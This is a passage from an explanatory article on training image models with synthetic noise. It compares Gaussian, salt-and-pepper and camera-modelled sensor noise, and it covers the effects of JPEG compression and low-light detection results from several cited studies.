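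The CIFAR-100 results don't fit the rule so well. The Wide ResNet is convolutional, yet Gaussian noise gave it a lower average error on corrupted images than salt-and-pepper noise in all five comparisons. Without other augmentations, the error was 47.5% with Gaussian noise and 49.3% with salt-and-pepper noise. The two performed about equally on clean images.

The two ImageNet networks differed in training as well as architecture. Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 for 50 epochs with stochastic gradient descent and the transformer for 30 epochs with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Either difference could affect how a network responds to noise. For a new model, it is safer to try both types of noise and compare the results on held-out images than to choose one by architecture alone.

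## Does synthetic noise prepare a model for real cameras?

Simple pixel noise only partly prepares a model for real cameras. Sensor noise varies with brightness, and the camera smooths, stretches and compresses it before the picture reaches a classifier. In very low light, the little direct evidence favours training on noise that imitates the sensor over training on plain Gaussian noise. In tests with varied camera settings, exposure probably matters more than either kind of noise.

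### How a sensor produces noise

During an exposure, each pixel of a sensor converts photons into electrons, and the electronics turn the charge into a number. Photons arrive at random, so two identical exposures give slightly different counts, a variation called shot noise. A pixel that collects N electrons on average has a standard deviation of √N, so brighter pixels have more noise, but less in proportion to their signal. The electronics add read noise, which doesn't depend on the amount of light.

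Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, use the standard model for raw data, the sensor's output before processing:

variance = a·x + b

Here x is the expected pixel value, a·x is the shot noise and b is the read noise. Both a and b grow with the gain, the amplification that photographers set as ISO. To measure a and b, Yoshimura and colleagues took bursts of 100 photographs of a colour chart and compared each pixel's average with its variance. At each gain, a straight-line fit explained about 98–99% of the differences in variance.

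Suppose a pixel reaches its maximum value at 1,000 electrons and the read noise has a standard deviation of 5 electrons. On a scale from 0 to 1, a is then 0.001 and b is 0.000025.

| | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value x | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 0.000035 | 0.000825 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0059 | 0.029 |
| Noise as a share of the signal | 59% | 3.6% |

The bright pixel has almost five times as much noise as the dark pixel, but the dark pixel's noise is more than half of its signal. Gaussian noise with a single σ can match the noise level of only one of them.

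The noise model usually treats shot noise as Gaussian with a varying strength. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) accepts this approximation for daylight and moderately low light but not for extreme darkness. *ELVIS* (2025) also considers it too inaccurate in low light. A pixel that collects three electrons on average will collect none about 5% of the time, but the Gaussian approximation gives it a negative count, which is impossible, about 4% of the time.

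Other faults become visible in low light. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (Lin, Morris and colleagues, 2025) adds banding, which shifts whole rows or columns of pixels, and repeating patterns from electrical interference. These faults vary so much between sensors that *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) describes capturing them all with a physical model as impossible.

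Defective pixels are the closest real counterpart to salt-and-pepper noise. Cameras commonly detect them and fill them in from neighbouring pixels, so few should reach a finished photograph. How often they remain in photographs is poorly documented, and neither Yoshimura and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues include them in their noise models. But at p = 0.05, a 12-megapixel sensor would have 600,000 defective pixels, far more than any working camera should have. Salt-and-pepper noise at the usual training strengths therefore resembles badly corrupted data more than the output of an ordinary camera.

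### From raw data to a finished photograph

Most sensors have a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, so the camera has to estimate the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. In the simplest method, a missing value is the average of two neighbours. If the neighbours have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the estimate's noise has standard deviation 0.71σ and a correlation of 0.71 with the noise in each neighbour. Noise that was independent from pixel to pixel now forms small coloured patches. Colour correction then mixes the three channels, which correlates their noise as well.

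Denoising removes fine grain more easily than broad blotches, so the remaining noise is coarser. This matters because Yin and colleagues found that training on white noise gives little protection against low-frequency noise.

Tone adjustment brightens the shadows, often by raising each value to the power 1/2.2. In the example above, the dark pixel rises from 0.01 to 0.12. A change of one standard deviation in the raw value then moves it up by 0.029 or down by 0.041, while the bright pixel moves by about 0.015 either way. The dark pixel ends up with more than twice as much noise as the bright one, and its noise is lopsided and no longer Gaussian. Adding speckle noise to a finished photograph produces the opposite pattern, because speckle noise is stronger in brighter pixels.

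JPEG compression divides the picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. Rounding one pattern's strength changes pixels across the whole block, so the pixel errors within a block are correlated too. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) criticises earlier methods for adding noise to finished images, because this often ignores how the camera's processing changes the noise.

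Shrinking a photograph can remove much of its noise. When a program averages a 12-megapixel photograph down to 224 × 224 pixels, each new pixel combines about 240 old ones, which reduces independent noise by a factor of about 15 and correlated noise by less. A classifier given a whole daylight photograph may therefore receive very little sensor noise, while a detector run at full resolution to find small, distant objects receives all of it.

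### The effect of JPEG compression

Ford and colleagues found that JPEG compression can undo most of the benefit of noise training. Their noise-trained Inception v3 was 57% accurate on ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the benchmark's stored JPEG files with the same corruption. In one example, the network correctly identified a noisy image of a space shuttle with 99% confidence but labeled the compressed version a submarine, although people can hardly see the difference.

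The same thing happened at other severities. Averaged over all five, noise training improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the noise was added in memory, but by less than 4 points on the stored files. Noise training had also improved accuracy on the benchmark's JPEG corruption, so the network could handle compression alone but had trouble with noise that had been compressed. This is probably because it had learned to handle noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression removes that independence.

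Noise training can work despite compression, since Rusak and colleagues' fine-tuned Inception v3 did much better on the same stored files. But a good result on uncompressed noise is no evidence that a network can handle compressed noise. An obvious remedy would be to compress some of the training images after adding noise, but Ford and colleagues did not test this.

### Simple noise against modelled noise

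Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They darkened the photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and trained a small object detector, YOLOv11n, on them, adding one of four kinds of noise in each training run. They then tested each trained detector on photographs taken with a Sony camera at its highest ISO. The realism column shows how far each synthetic noise was from real noise in a separate set of photographs from five cameras, so lower is better.

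| Training noise | Distance from real noise | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian | 0.458 | 18.5% |
| Brightness-dependent Gaussian | 0.358 | 25.2% |
| Starlight, a learned noise generator | 0.444 | 25.3% |
| Five noise types with estimated settings | 0.347 | 29.9% |

Making the noise depend on brightness raised average precision by almost seven points, and adding the other noise types raised it by nearly five more. The ranking is plausible, but the test had only 16 scenes, and its labels came from running a standard version of the same detector on clean photographs. Lin and colleagues' method also estimated its noise settings from the test photographs, so part of its lead may come from better-chosen noise strengths. The realism score predicts detection poorly, since Starlight scored almost as badly as plain Gaussian noise but led to much better detection.

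All four methods added noise to finished images. Yoshimura and colleagues instead altered the raw data and then applied the camera's processing. Darkening a photograph also shrinks the noise already in it, so their method calculates how much noise is missing and adds only that amount. They trained a person detector on 18,880 images, mostly taken in normal light, and tested it on 2,800 images that were extremely dark or had very high contrast. Camera shake blurred about half of the test images.

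| Changes to brightness, colour and blur | Simple tone curve | Tuned tone curve | Full camera processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After processing | 20.4% | – | 46.8% |
| Before processing, no noise added | 43.3% | 43.8% | – |
| Before processing, noise corrected | 45.3% | 48.3% | – |

Yoshimura and colleagues emphasise that their method raises average precision from 20.4% to 45.3%. Of those 25 points, 23 come from changing the images before processing and only two come from the noise. With the tuned tone curve, the noise correction added 4.5 points. The best result is only 1.5 points above conventional augmentation with the camera's full processing. They did not test plain Gaussian noise, so the experiment shows that correct noise helps but not how much better it is than Gaussian noise.

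*Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) reports a larger benefit for a network that outlines each object. The researchers photographed 2,230 scenes twice with a Canon camera, once with a long exposure and once with an exposure 10 to 100 times shorter to simulate darkness. Training on ordinary bright photographs gave an average precision of 31.6% on the dark raw images. Converting the training photographs to imitate raw data raised it to 33.8%, adding sensor noise without the conversion raised it to 35.1%, and doing both raised it to 38.0%. Training on real dark images gave 39.0%, so the synthetic data closed most of the gap. This study also did not test plain Gaussian noise.

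The same study suggests that camera processing does little harm when the training images have gone through it too. With 14-bit precision, networks trained and tested on real dark images reached 39.0% on raw data and 38.7% on processed images. Processed images with the usual 8 bits gave 35.5%, so most of the loss came from rounding to 256 brightness levels. The processing included colour and tone adjustment but apparently no denoising or JPEG compression, so the result doesn't contradict Ford and colleagues' warning.

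### Photographs taken under varied settings

ImageNet-ES tests classifiers on new photographs instead of altered files. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them in total, with the room lights on or off and different ISO values, shutter speeds and apertures. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy on 200 classes. In the table, digital alterations include colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment, which passes pictures through image-processing networks with deliberately damaged weights.

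| Fine-tuning images | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With digital alterations | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With real captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on digitally altered images raised the ImageNet-C score by more than six points but didn't improve results on real photographs. Training on real captures helped with the photographs but not with ImageNet-C, though the captures came from the same camera and studio as the test photographs, which makes that test easier.

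However, Baek and colleagues also found that a published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% across the manual settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary one. The higher-scoring network had also trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, according to the paper, so the gain may not come from the alterations. The fine-tuning experiment used only about 1,000 original pictures, which may be too few for strong alterations to help. Together, the two results don't settle whether digital alterations prepare a network for real cameras.

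Neither result isolates noise training, and ImageNet-ES tests changes in brightness more than noise. Between the darkest and brightest test settings, the ISO changes by a factor of 64, the exposure time by 250 and the light through the aperture by about 10. Together these change the recorded brightness by a factor of about 160,000, so many pictures must be almost black or completely white. Noise training can't recover the detail missing from such pictures, but better camera settings can keep it from being lost. With the best settings, the small network EfficientNet-B0 reached 83.8%, while a model with about 120 times as many parameters reached 79.1% with automatic exposure.

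Photographing a screen also differs from photographing objects that reflect light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the objects as printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting, compared with two in the original ImageNet-ES.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) took a ResNet-50 trained with speckle noise and tested it on real blurry photographs. The table compares its error rates with those of other methods.

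| ResNet-50 training | Simulated blur | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 74% | 71.6% |

Speckle training reduced the error on real blur by 1.8 points, less than half of AugMix's improvement. Methods ranked similarly on real and simulated blur, which supports using ImageNet-C to compare them. But the gains were smaller on real photographs, and this test did not measure performance on real noise. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that varied data augmentation did not markedly improve performance on pictures of shopfronts taken with different cameras and in different years and countries.

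### Detecting people in the dark

Failing to detect a pedestrian at night can be fatal, but test sets contain few very dark examples. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) examined test data in which fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people were imaged with an average of less than 100 electrons per pixel. Detection results on these real images hardly changed with brightness, which made the detector look robust to darkness.

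Pais and colleagues created darker versions of bright raw images by reducing the number of electrons and matching the noise to the new level. For example, a pixel with 1,000 electrons has shot noise of about 32 electrons. Dividing both numbers by 100 gives 10 electrons with noise of 0.32, but a real pixel with 10 electrons has noise of about 3.2, so the noise has to be increased tenfold.

On the synthetic images, average precision fell from about 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and the detector found no people below 3.5 electrons. Some of this drop occurred because the camera's gain stayed fixed, so the images also got darker. To check the method, Pais and colleagues compared real dark images with synthetic ones at matching brightness, object size and ISO. Noise-matched images gave results closer to the real ones than simple darkening did. On several measures, including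 overall average precision, only the noise-matched results were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones. The comparison used three runs of 500 pairs, so it could have missed small differences.

This is good evidence that modelled noise can fill gaps in a test set, but it is only indirect evidence about training, because Pais and colleagues did not train on the synthetic images.

### When to model the camera

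Simple noise is a reasonable choice for well-lit photographs shrunk before classification, and for pictures from unknown cameras. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) states that its sensor model can't handle surveillance video or pictures from the internet, because their raw data are missing. For such images, it makes sense to vary the noise strength and include compressed noisy images in both training and testing.

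Modelling the camera is worth the effort when a system has to work in the dark, uses raw data or looks for small objects at full resolution. The brightness-dependent model is a natural place to start because it needs only a few hundred photographs of a colour chart. A fuller model helps some sensors much more than others. In *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, training networks on the fuller model to remove noise from raw images taken at exposures 100 times too short improved image quality by 3.0 decibels on a Sony camera but by only 0.3 on a Canon.

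Exact calibration may not be necessary. The same study reached comparable quality on a new camera by drawing the noise settings from three other cameras. Even a small set of labelled photographs from the target camera is the best check on any of these choices, because it also includes the exposure, blur and compression that a noise model leaves out.
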